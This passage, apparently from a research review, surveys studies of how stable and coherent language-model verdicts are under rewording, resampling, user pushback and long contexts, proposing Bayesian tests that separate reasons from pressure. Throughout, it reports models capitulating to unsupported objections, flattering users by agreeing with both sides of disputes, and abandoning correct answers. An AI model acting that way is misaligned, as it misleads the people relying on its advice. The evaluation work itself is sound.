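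*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions that ask for a choice between two options and have no readily checkable answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They recorded each model's answer at temperature zero, repeated the question ten times at temperature 1, and then tried an average of 4.2 equivalent rewordings. The rewordings swapped the order of the options, asked which was worse instead of better, did both, or replaced a word with a close substitute. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its default temperature because users can't change it.

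| Model | Questions with at least one reversal, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 |

The standard is severe, because a model with only a 2 per cent chance of reversing each time it is asked would fail on roughly 25 questions in 100 over about fourteen askings. In practice, some questions produced more reversals than others. All seven models reversed at least once on whether a software developer's or a financial analyst's job would be easier for an AI, and none did on whether a motorcycle or a train is safer.

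Vardi and Sedoc had about 21 people answer each question, who split evenly on the jobs and were unanimous about the train. All seven models reversed their verdicts under rewording more often on questions that divided people more. For reversals when the same question was repeated, this link was statistically clear in only four models. Some instability therefore indicates that the choice is close, and rewording seems to detect close choices better than resampling does.

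Models' stated confidence poorly predicted whether their verdicts would stay the same. One question was whether a musician does better to sell out a 100-seat venue or fill three quarters of a 1,000-seat one. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both reported 100 per cent confidence, but both reversed their answers when the question was repeated and when it was reworded.

### Changing the words

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, isolated the effect of wording by setting the temperature to zero. They took 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work and education, had a model write five paraphrases of each, and checked them by hand. Five models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". The researchers scored each model by how often its answers to a question's paraphrases matched its most common answer to that question. DeepSeek Reasoner,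 Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored about 90 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored somewhat lower.

Ninety per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a model that chose yes or no at random for every paraphrase would score about 69 per cent on this measure. At least three of any five yes-or-no answers must match. The researchers also compared the replies to the original questions with those to the paraphrases using Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two sets of answers. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three steadier models but only about 0.31 for the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Much of these two models' apparent consistency came from giving the same answer to most questions. For example, 85 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.31 when a model gives one of two answers about 87 per cent of the time.

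Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest kappa of the five models, meaning that rewording affected its opinions least. It also disagreed most with the others, matching each of them on between 33 and 48 per cent of prompts. The stability figures don't show which models were right.

Testing specific changes of wording can show which ones make a model's answers inconsistent, which random paraphrases don't reveal. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) compared several changes to yes-or-no questions. They replaced a word with a synonym or an antonym, or added a mild or strong phrase that seeks agreement. Many models said yes more often when the question sought agreement, and they were especially prone to inconsistent answers when a word was replaced with its antonym. An antonym should reverse the answer, so a model that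 says yes to "Is this defence strong?" should say no to "Is this defence weak?". Some of these tendencies were present before companies trained the models to act as assistants, and that training did not fully remove them.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to a neutral choice, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, with their answers when asked "Is this clause valid?" or asked to agree or disagree. The models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, whereas people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them.

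*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. A model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question may be drawn to the word itself, to its place in the list of options, or to the act of endorsing something. Huang separated these influences in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some trials asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether the model opposed it. Huang also swapped the printed order of the options and, in further trials, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

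The pulls differed from model to model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, changing "approve" to "oppose" produced an inconsistency of −0.91, on a scale where 0 is perfectly consistent and −1 is a total pull towards "no". About three quarters of this came from a pull towards the word "no" and the rest from a pull towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, indistinguishable from zero, and would have passed an ordinary consistency test. With neutral labels, however, it had the study's strongest preference for the affirmative verdict (+0.42), whichever label stood for it. There is no general bias towards "yes" or "no" to correct for, and a study's result depends on which models it includes and how it prints the options.

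Reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. In Sonnet 4.5, it moved the inconsistency 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum amount of reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position but not the effect of the answer word.

The funder can avoid much of the problem by not forcing a one-word answer. When Huang had the models rate each course of action on a numerical scale, differently worded scales gave similar results, with a typical spread of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models record the decision in each reply. Those two models agreed on 99.3 per cent of replies and never recorded opposite decisions. The recorded decisions also matched the numerical ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87.

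### Why the findings differ

Older studies contradict one another. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) on statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, and found that larger models' positions were more stable when the prompt changed. Moore and colleagues (2024) tested large open models and GPT-4o on about eight thousand value-laden questions. They found the models relatively consistent across paraphrases, across multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese, though less so on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

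*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) used a testing framework called PERSIST to collect over two million responses to personality questionnaires from 25 open models. Merely reordering the questions could shift a model's scores considerably. Asking for reasoning sometimes increased the variation, and larger models were only slightly more stable. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales.

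The findings conflict partly because studies measure stability differently. If a model answers "4" nine times in ten and "5" or "3" the rest of the time, its standard deviation is about 0.3. PERSIST counts that as instability, and over a long questionnaire it can noticeably change a personality score. But the model almost never switches from agreeing to disagreeing, so the same answers would be rated very stable in a study that recorded only which side the model took.

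The mix of questions matters as well, and Huang gives a simple model of how:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here p is the probability that the model endorses a course of action, and θ is its underlying stance, from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly for). The letter m stands for the push from a given wording, and s for how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose two wordings push by 0.1 in opposite directions and s is 0.2. If the model is exactly undecided, the two wordings give 62 per cent and 38 per cent, so the wording decides which verdict is more likely. If its stance is 0.8, they give 99 per cent and 97 per cent, and the effect of the wording is hard to see.

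The same model will therefore look stable to a researcher who asks mostly clear questions and unstable to one who asks close ones. In Huang's results, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning showed almost no effect of the answer word even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it, so it was robust in that respect. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unaffected by the change of question, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted model suggests that two strong opposing effects were cancelling out.

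This also explains why Moore and colleagues found less consistency on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving. It suggests that published averages will understate how unstable a choice like the one between A and B is, because people need an adviser only when neither proposal is obviously better.

Model size and release date account for some of the remaining differences. Vardi and Sedoc found that the more capable models in each family they tested reversed their verdicts on fewer questions. However, Huang found some bias toward a particular word, position or verdict in every configuration tested, and the newest models were not the least biased.

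### What counts as the same question

Every figure for how much verdicts vary with rewording depends on a judgment that the versions of the question mean the same thing. If they don't, a change of verdict may be correct.

Order is the easiest case to interpret because moving B to the top of the page adds nothing to either proposal. If any of the funder's rows shows instability, the third does. Listing a proposal first could slightly suggest that she prefers it, but she can remove that suggestion by telling the model that the order is random.

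The answer format should not matter either, whether the model chooses a letter, rates both proposals or writes a paragraph, as long as the same answers are available. A model that regards the proposals as equal can say so in a paragraph but not in a forced choice. Rewording a question can also accidentally make it incompatible with its answer options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to paraphrase a survey question whose opening words were incomplete without the answer options. Given only those opening words, the model misunderstood the question and wrote five versions that the original options could not answer. A tester who used them would have mistaken answers to different questions for changed answers to the same question. The researchers now show the paraphrasing model the options and have a model check that they still fit.

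For the same reason, translating a question shouldn't change the verdict, provided that the words correspond. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes chatbots that answered what looked like the same question differently in English and Japanese. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, none of the chatbots defended both answers as right on the grounds that the key terms differ in meaning between the two languages. Such differences are a minor worry for the funder's question, since "which should I fund?" translates easily, though a term like "alignment" may not.

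Paraphrases are harder to interpret because a small change in wording can change the question. One of Alhetelah and Ahmad's original questions was "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" A paraphrase asked, "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who supports generous loans but opposes free tuition could answer no to the first and yes to the second without contradiction. Only one of the researchers checked the paraphrases, so some of the reported inconsistency may be reasonable answers to different questions.

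The funder's own wordings have this flaw. "Which proposal deserves the grant?" is about merit, while the answer to "Which of these two should I fund?" could depend on her circumstances, such as whether another funder is likely to pay for A anyway. That difference could justify the model's slightly weaker support for A in her second row, but not the reversal in her third.

Other rewordings keep the subject but hint at an answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not probable that...?" can sound as if the speaker expects a yes. If the asker knows the subject, a small rise in the model's probability might be warranted, but a change from a confident no to a confident yes would not be, since the phrase contains no argument.

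Antonyms add no such hint, but many aren't true opposites. A middling proposal is neither strong nor weak, and someone with no opinion neither approves nor opposes. So a model that says no to both questions may be neutral. Huang's use of A and B as option labels helps to test this. If Sonnet 4.5 had been neutral, it should have kept rejecting both statements under those labels. Instead, its preference for the negative verdict disappeared, which suggests that it had favoured the word "no".

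Vardi and Sedoc address this problem by sorting changed questions according to scope. If the original question is about managers, a version about HR managers is narrower and one about employees is broader. If the recommendation reverses on an equivalent version, they take that as evidence that it has no support. If it reverses on a narrower version, they treat the difference between the two questions as a condition the user needs to settle. If a model prefers A in general but B for a team without security experience, that difference is useful to the funder.

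They also checked their sorting with 18 raters who had not seen the models' answers. The raters compared 24 pairs of original and altered questions. On the eight supposedly equivalent pairs, 78.5 per cent of their judgments were that the two versions were about equally broad. A majority accepted each of these pairs, so the disagreement came from individual raters and not from a few obviously bad rewordings. Equally broad questions can still differ in meaning, so averaging a model's answers over many rewordings, a technique known as opinion fuzzing, may combine answers to slightly different questions.

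## How verdicts change during and between conversations

Suppose the funder asks her model whether Proposal A's attackers will break most current defences within a year. The model puts the probability at 0.7, then lowers it to 0.4 after she replies. Whether this drop is a fault depends on what she said, because a good researcher changes position when given a reason. Differences between resampled verdicts are easier to interpret because the model receives the same input each time.

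### How far an objection should move a verdict

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the right size for the change:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

A probability of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Suppose the funder mentions a pilot in which the attackers broke only two defences out of ten. If a result that poor had a 10 per cent chance when the claim is true and a 40 per cent chance when it is false, the result is four times as likely if the claim is false. Dividing the odds by four gives 0.58, which is a probability of about 0.37. A model that lowers its probability by about that much has made a warranted update.

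Now suppose she only asks "Are you sure?", which people may do slightly more often when an answer is wrong. If she asks it after 30 per cent of wrong answers and 25 per cent of right ones, the model should lower its confidence from 0.7 to 0.66. A drop to 0.4 would be instability, because her question provides almost no evidence. Staying at 0.7 after hearing about the pilot would be stubbornness, and the same model can show both faults. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which models were overconfident in their first answers and then overreacted to contradiction.

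Many benchmarks count changes of stance without checking whether they were justified. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a new test of how models respond to users over several turns, examined the changes counted by two existing tests. The first, SYCON Bench, records whether a model keeps its stance through five rounds of pushback. On scenarios that the researchers wrote to include good reasons for changing, 14 of the 25 flips were correct updates. Of 40 replies flagged under the second test, SycEval, nine were valid corrections.

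Knowing the right answer helps but isn't essential. *BASIL* (2025) needs no answer key because it compares the change in a model's view with the change Bayes' rule would require. The funder could do something similar by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how likely the pilot result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

### Pressure from a user who disagrees

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Training probably causes some of it, because companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to raters who rewarded agreement. The wording of a user's objection also matters. *Not One Belief* separated the effect of telling a model it is wrong from the effect of the alternative answer that users often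 supply with the objection. For short factual answers, the alternative answer accounted for almost all of the effect. So "I think it's B" may sway a model much more than "I think you're wrong", even though neither gives a reason.

In an early experiment by Laban and colleagues, models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers after being asked "are you sure?". For *Firm or Fickle?* (2025), Li, Miao and colleagues wrote eight follow-up messages, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think and a false claim of agreement. Six models answered multiple-choice questions and then received either one message repeated for eight rounds or all eight messages in random order. A model's initial accuracy was a poor guide to whether its answers would last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best initial accuracy, 85 per cent, but averaged only 63 per cent over the follow-up rounds,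 while GPT-4o started at 78 per cent and averaged 71.

Li and colleagues sent follow-up messages only when the model's first answer was correct. Since none of these messages gave a good reason to change, every first change was a capitulation, meaning a change of verdict caused by pressure alone. But a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, so the design can't detect whether a model would also resist good reasons to change.

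He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, tracked changes in both directions. They sent "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row and modelled the results as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here the two states are a right answer and a wrong one. If r is the chance that a challenge turns a right answer wrong, and w is the chance that it turns a wrong answer right, accuracy settles in the long run at

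w / (w + r)

The starting accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose that each time the funder asks "are you sure?", the model switches from A to B 10 per cent of the time and from B to A 15 per cent of the time. After nine challenges, it will favour A with a probability of 63 per cent if it started with A and 55 per cent if it started with B, so its final verdict carries little of the information that was in its first.

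Gemini 1.5 Flash started at 41 per cent accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, and the chain predicted that repeated "Are you sure?" messages would eventually lower this to 26 per cent. That figure is an extrapolation, since accuracy never fell below 36 per cent in the ten turns the researchers ran. When they repeated the question nine times without challenging the answer, accuracy moved by at most 2.8 points, so most of the decline came from the challenges. GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and gained roughly two points, which even random switching could produce when nearly every answer is wrong.

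In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) derives the same expression as a break-even point. A challenge raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is below w/(w + r) and lowers it if it is above. Lee tested small open models with the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that the result depends on how much the model may write before it answers again.

| Qwen3-4B's reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
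|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

This complicates the Bayesian test. The challenge carried almost no evidence, but it prompted the model to check its work, and the model found real errors. The model's new reasoning can therefore justify a change of verdict after "are you sure?" Lee didn't include a neutral request to check again, so it is unclear whether the user's disagreement had any effect beyond prompting a second look. The funder's problem is harder because she has no answer key for checking which changes are corrections.

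Newer models still give in to false claims about problems they can solve. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on statics, the part of engineering that deals with forces in structures at rest. Each model received a student's correct solution and a message claiming that it was wrong. Three recent open-weight models rejected the correct solution on 34.6 per cent of the problems they had solved themselves, with rates ranging from 20 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 50 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash. Inability to solve the problems is therefore an unlikely explanation.

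Users often give reasons when they disagree. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's reasoning to challenge the other. In one condition, the reasoning was presented as a user's reply to the model's answer. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate. Models accepted the opposing answer more often when it came from a user. The argument was the same in both conditions, so its quality can't explain the difference, even when nobody knows the right answer. The funder can run a similar side-by-side comparison by pasting the model's case for A and her own objection into a new conversation, without saying whose is whose, and asking which is stronger.

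Kim and Khashabi also found that a rebuttal with detailed reasoning was more persuasive than a bare one, even when its conclusion was wrong. A model may respond to the presence of an argument without checking whether the argument is sound.

People change their minds too, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with them using ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers built 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one successful and one not, and had eight models play the original poster and judge each reply. The models' agreement with the real posters was slight, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite erred mostly by accepting unsuccessful replies. It accepted about 75 per cent of them, and 84 per cent of the successful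 ones. GLM-4.7 erred mostly by rejecting successful replies, accepting about 38 per cent of them and 27 per cent of the unsuccessful ones.

Long replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models. People also responded to new material and assertive language, while the models preferred replies that used much the same words as the original post. These results don't show which models update well, because the models were judged against what persuaded a particular person. People reject sound arguments and accept bad ones, so a model that disagreed with the poster may have been right. The models were also predicting a change in an assigned opinion, which might differ from how they revise their own answers.

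### Who the user is and what they think

A user's identity can be evidence. Suppose an expert who is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time says, without giving a reason, that Proposal A's attackers will fail. If she formed her opinion independently, her disagreement is four times as likely when the model's claim is false as when it is true, so the model's confidence in the claim should fall from 0.7 to 0.37, the same shift as in the pilot. If the model starts out more reliable than the expert, with a confidence of 0.9, it should fall only to 0.69 and keep its verdict.

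In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Continuing from the same first answer each time, the researchers separately asked the model to reflect, told it that another assistant disagreed, and told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The disagreeing assistant gave no reasons.

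Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o mini abandoned 16.9 per cent of its right answers when the disagreement came from an expert and 10.0 per cent when it came from an unnamed assistant. Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but the difference was too small to prevent a net loss. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it must change wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones to keep its accuracy unchanged. In a variant where the expert also gave an argument, GPT-4o mini fixed 70 per cent of its errors but still lost 19.7 points, because 92 per cent of its answers had been right and it abandoned 28 per cent of those.

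The expert label made Claude Sonnet 4 reverse more often but didn't clearly change its accuracy. Models responded sensibly to some descriptions of the source. When Tang and Lin added that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate fell from 7.8 to 1.4 per cent.

A smaller test covered four newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy when an expert disagreed with it, and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever reversed its answer and was the only model in the study whose accuracy didn't fall. Attributing the same argument, word for word, to an expert instead of an unnamed assistant raised reversals by an average of 2 points across the four newer models, compared with 4 to 6 points for three older ones. This effect seems to be shrinking, though the two groups were tested in separate runs.

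A user's manner can also affect a model's answers. In *Firm or Fickle?*, GPT-4o averaged 64 per cent over the follow-up rounds when its instructions described a friendly user, and about 71 per cent by default. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) pressed models to give up basic beliefs, and found that a model that had held firm on a topic in a factual dispute could shift when the user demanded personal trust instead. Another of its prompts used the argument that a model aware of its limits must treat every claim as equally uncertain. This argument applies equally to all claims, so it is not evidence against any particular one.

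*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison for questions without a settled answer. Thirteen assistants discussed 38 topics in Portuguese, from abortion and pension reform to free will and vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user for five turns, as a supporter of a claim, an opponent or someone undecided. In some conversations the user asked for the assistant's opinion, and in others it argued without asking. The study counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent.

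The median assistant sided with both users on 50 per cent of topics when they asked for its opinion and on 79 per cent when they argued. When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick sided with both on 95 per cent of topics, GPT-5.4 on 76, Opus 4.6 on 37, Kimi K2 on 24 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8. In a sample of conversations, only about a third kept the same verdict through all five turns.

Nogueira and colleagues found that Opus 4.6, playing the user, overturned 71 per cent of the positions that an assistant had already taken, while a much weaker model in the same role overturned 59 per cent. They didn't score whether the arguments were sound, so Opus may have given better reasons or may just have been better at rhetoric.

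However, the design does offer a way to tell. The researchers assigned the user's side in advance, so the side contained no information about the truth. Strong arguments should raise a model's credence in that side and surprisingly weak ones should lower it, and over many conversations its average credence should end up about where it started. If the average moves toward whichever side the user was given, the model is yielding to advocacy. The study recorded verdicts rather than credences, and a small change in credence can flip the verdict of a model near 0.5, so the study doesn't show how much of the mirroring was capitulation. But some assistants also agreed with users on both sides about vaccines, climate change and evolution, where no informed model should be near 0.5.

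Individual verdicts in the study also varied by chance. When the researchers reran 148 conversations with the same settings, 21 per cent ended in a different verdict.

### What builds up over a long session

After an hour's work, a model's context may hold articles, search results, the user's remarks and the model's own earlier replies. The model has no built-in way to separate evidence about the question from material that only sets a tone. A context full of one outlook can make the model more likely to produce text with that outlook, just as opening an answer with "Proposal A" makes it more likely to give reasons for A. The questionnaire study PERSIST also found that including the conversation history could make answers more variable.

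Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them a long task, and asked again. The task was debate, reading or research. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas or of whether to answer a risky request. In the reading task, models received political texts of up to 80,000 words, such as *The Conservative Mind*. In the research task, they searched the web and took notes. The researchers used the same 51 political survey questions to measure positions in the reading and research tasks.

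| Model | Verdicts changed after debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The main results don't include a control in which the model simply answers twice, so some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between samples. As a rough check, GPT-5's verdicts changed only 1.7 per cent of the time after research, so chance can't explain much of the 13.5 per cent after reading. The researchers also had models choose an action that implied a political position. GPT-5's choices changed 10.1 per cent of the time after reading and 9.9 per cent after research, and these changes could easily be noise.

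Research probably changed the models' verdicts less because the agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. This is mildly reassuring for a funder who lets a model search the web before it answers, but less so for a funder who pastes in a whole book.

Models tended to move towards the politics of the texts they read. Good arguments in the texts could explain this, so Geng and colleagues tried to remove them by blanking out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 had changed 90 per cent of its verdicts. With those sentences blanked out, it still changed between 83 and 90 per cent. This suggests that the general slant of the text influenced the verdicts more than any specific argument did. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because a sentence can bear on a question without resembling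 it.

*The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (Ratnakar and Raghavendra, 2025) introduces the Chameleon benchmark, which tracks how a model's verdicts change from turn to turn. It has 17,770 question-answer pairs in 1,180 conversations on disputed subjects such as gene editing and AI ethics. In each conversation, a model answers fifteen questions about one topic and receives up to twenty new web pages before each answer. GPT-4o then labels the answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear. The label could change up to fourteen times per conversation. On average, it changed about nine times for GPT-4o mini, between five and six times for Llama 4 Maverick, and just under two times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Temperature made almost no difference.

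These numbers are hard to interpret as instability because 30 to 40 per cent of the questions are designed to ask for counter-evidence, criticise a method, pose a hypothetical or call for trade-offs. A model that answers "What evidence contradicts this?" will sound critical even if its view hasn't changed. The new web pages may also contain good reasons to change. The benchmark's headline Chameleon Score is also hard to interpret because it combines stance changes with confidence and with how often the model reuses its sources. A model that never changed its stance but cited the same pages throughout would score 0.58, and the benchmark treats anything above 0.5 as a severe reliability problem.

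Starting a new conversation normally clears the context, so an easy test for drift is to compare a verdict from the end of a long session with one from a fresh conversation. This test can fail if the assistant keeps notes between conversations. If the funder argued for A last month, her preference may already be in the new conversation's context. *BeliefShift* (2026) compares models with and without retrieved memories, and part of the benchmark tests whether they can distinguish new evidence from conversational pressure.

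### A test that separates reasons from pressure

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) comes close to cleanly separating the effects of evidence and pressure. The researchers wrote 36 scenarios in fields such as medicine, finance and science, each with a claim to judge. In each scenario, a model received relevant evidence, pressure from someone with a stake in the answer, both, or neither. The evidence and the pressure favoured the same conclusion, so the researchers could compare their effects directly.

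The effects of evidence and pressure depended on how the question was asked. Movement scores ran from −1 to 1, where 1 means every comparison moved towards the favoured conclusion. When Qwen3-8B had to support or oppose the claim, the score was 0.35 for evidence and 0.12 for pressure. When it had to recommend an action, evidence had no clear effect and the score for pressure was 0.18. A funder who asks "Should I fund A?" may therefore be more exposed to pressure than one who asks whether A will work. Telling a model to resist pressure didn't reliably help. With that instruction, Gemma 3 12B followed the pressure less but moved more overall, because it sometimes moved against the pressure.

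The models were small, and none of the messages contained a bad argument. To find out whether a model responds to reasons or only to things that look like reasons, the funder needs three versions of the same conversation. She asks the model for a probability and saves the conversation after its reply. She then continues from that reply with a sound objection in one version, an unsound objection of the same length and tone in another, and a statement of disagreement with no argument in the third. She pads the third to the same length because longer replies tend to be more persuasive. A fourth version, which only asks the model to check its answer, shows how much the probability would change without any objection or disagreement.

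Four hypothetical models each start by giving a claim a 0.70 probability of being true. If a sound objection is four times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, they might respond to one as follows.

| Model | Asked to check | Sound objection | Unsound objection | Disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to reasons | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Responds to anything that resembles a reason | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
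| Capitulates | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Stubborn | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A test with only the sound objection couldn't distinguish the first three models, and the stubborn model would get a perfect score if the test included only disagreement. The funder should run each version many times, because a single pair of replies could differ by chance. She should also write objections to both proposals. Otherwise, a model that drifts towards B for some other reason would seem to be responding to her objections to A.

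Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 58 per cent of its errors when Tang and Lin gave it an argument for the right answer, and abandoned 25 per cent of its right answers when they gave it an argument for the wrong one. The model distinguished good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but the 58 per cent figure is based on only 26 questions.

On research questions, the hard part is deciding which objections are sound. One solution is to keep the objection's wording the same and change the proposal. The objection "A tests defences only against attacks their builders have already seen" is serious if proposal A describes such a test, and false if A keeps its attacks secret until the day of the test. In both cases, the model can check the objection against the proposal's text. The two versions may start with different probabilities, so the funder should measure each change from that version's starting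 probability.

This works for objections about what a proposal contains. For objections about what matters, such as whether benchmarks are worth building, she would need experts to rate the arguments beforehand and would have to drop some because the experts disagree. The same messages can test for drift. If she sends them at the start of a session and again after an hour of reading, the starting probabilities will show whether the reading moved the model's view, and how much the messages then change those probabilities will show whether it also made the model easier to sway.

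## Whether a model's verdicts fit together

A model can pick Proposal A in every sample, and keep picking it when the funder objects without giving a reason, because it has a stock answer. Repeating the question won't expose this, but asking related questions might. A model that predicts attackers will break most current defences within a year shouldn't also advise the funder to rely on those defences for the next two. Coherence is the degree to which a model's verdicts on related questions are consistent with each other under the rules of logic and probability. If having a view includes reasoning from it, a model's verdicts need to be coherent as well as stable to count as views.

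The most basic constraint concerns two claims, X and Y:

P(X) ≥ P(X and Y)

(Textbooks usually write A and B, but here those letters name the proposals.) The constraint holds because X happens whenever X and Y both happen.

Suppose the funder asks a model how likely attackers are to break most current defences against prompt injection within a year, and it answers 0.55. In a separate conversation, she asks the same model how likely it is that attackers will do this and developers will respond by retraining their models on the new attacks. It answers 0.62. Either number would look sensible by itself, but they can't both be right. The model may have given the second scenario a higher number because the added detail made it seem more plausible, a mistake that people make too.

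A bettor could profit from the conflict. If the model traded $100 tickets at these prices, the bettor could buy a ticket on X from it for $55 and sell it a ticket on both events for $62. The bettor would keep $7 whatever happened and win another $100 if the attackers succeeded and the developers didn't retrain.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this idea into a score. It treats a model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, a program that accepts every trade but raises its price as people buy. The score is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. A set of answers fails if that profit is at least 0.01, which is one cent when the market's scale is set to $1. The funder's pair would yield about half a cent and pass. Answers of 0.01 and 0.08 are also seven points apart but would yield about 3.5 cents and fail. This makes some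 sense, since an 8 per cent chance is eight times as large as a 1 per cent chance.

### Telling noise from incoherence

Two single replies can break the constraint even when the model is coherent on average. Suppose the model's replies average 0.60 for X and 0.55 for both events, but individual replies vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the funder draws one reply to each question, the reply for both events will be higher about one time in three. If she averages 25 replies to each, this will happen only about 1 per cent of the time. If the true averages are instead 0.55 for X and 0.62 for both events, averaging 25 replies to each question will almost always reveal the violation.

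Noise causes more trouble when two answers should be equal, as with two wordings of one question, because the averages of two sets of samples hardly ever match exactly. Oesterheld, in *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, corrects for this by estimating the squared gap between the model's true averages as

(x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ)/n

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two sample averages, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the variances of the replies, and n is the number of replies to each wording. The subtracted term is the squared gap that noise alone would produce. With 20 replies to each wording, averages of 0.55 and 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimate is 0.0049 − 0.0010 = 0.0039, which corresponds to a real gap of about six points. With only two replies to each, the same averages give 0.0049 − 0.0100, which is negative because the observed gap is smaller than noise alone would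 typically produce.

Oesterheld then divides by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset. Without that step, a model that gave everything nearly the same score would look very consistent.

The funder should average out the noise if she wants to know whether the model has a coherent view. But if she plans to act on a single reply to each question, she should leave the noise in, because it will affect her decisions too.

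### Checking models that nobody can grade

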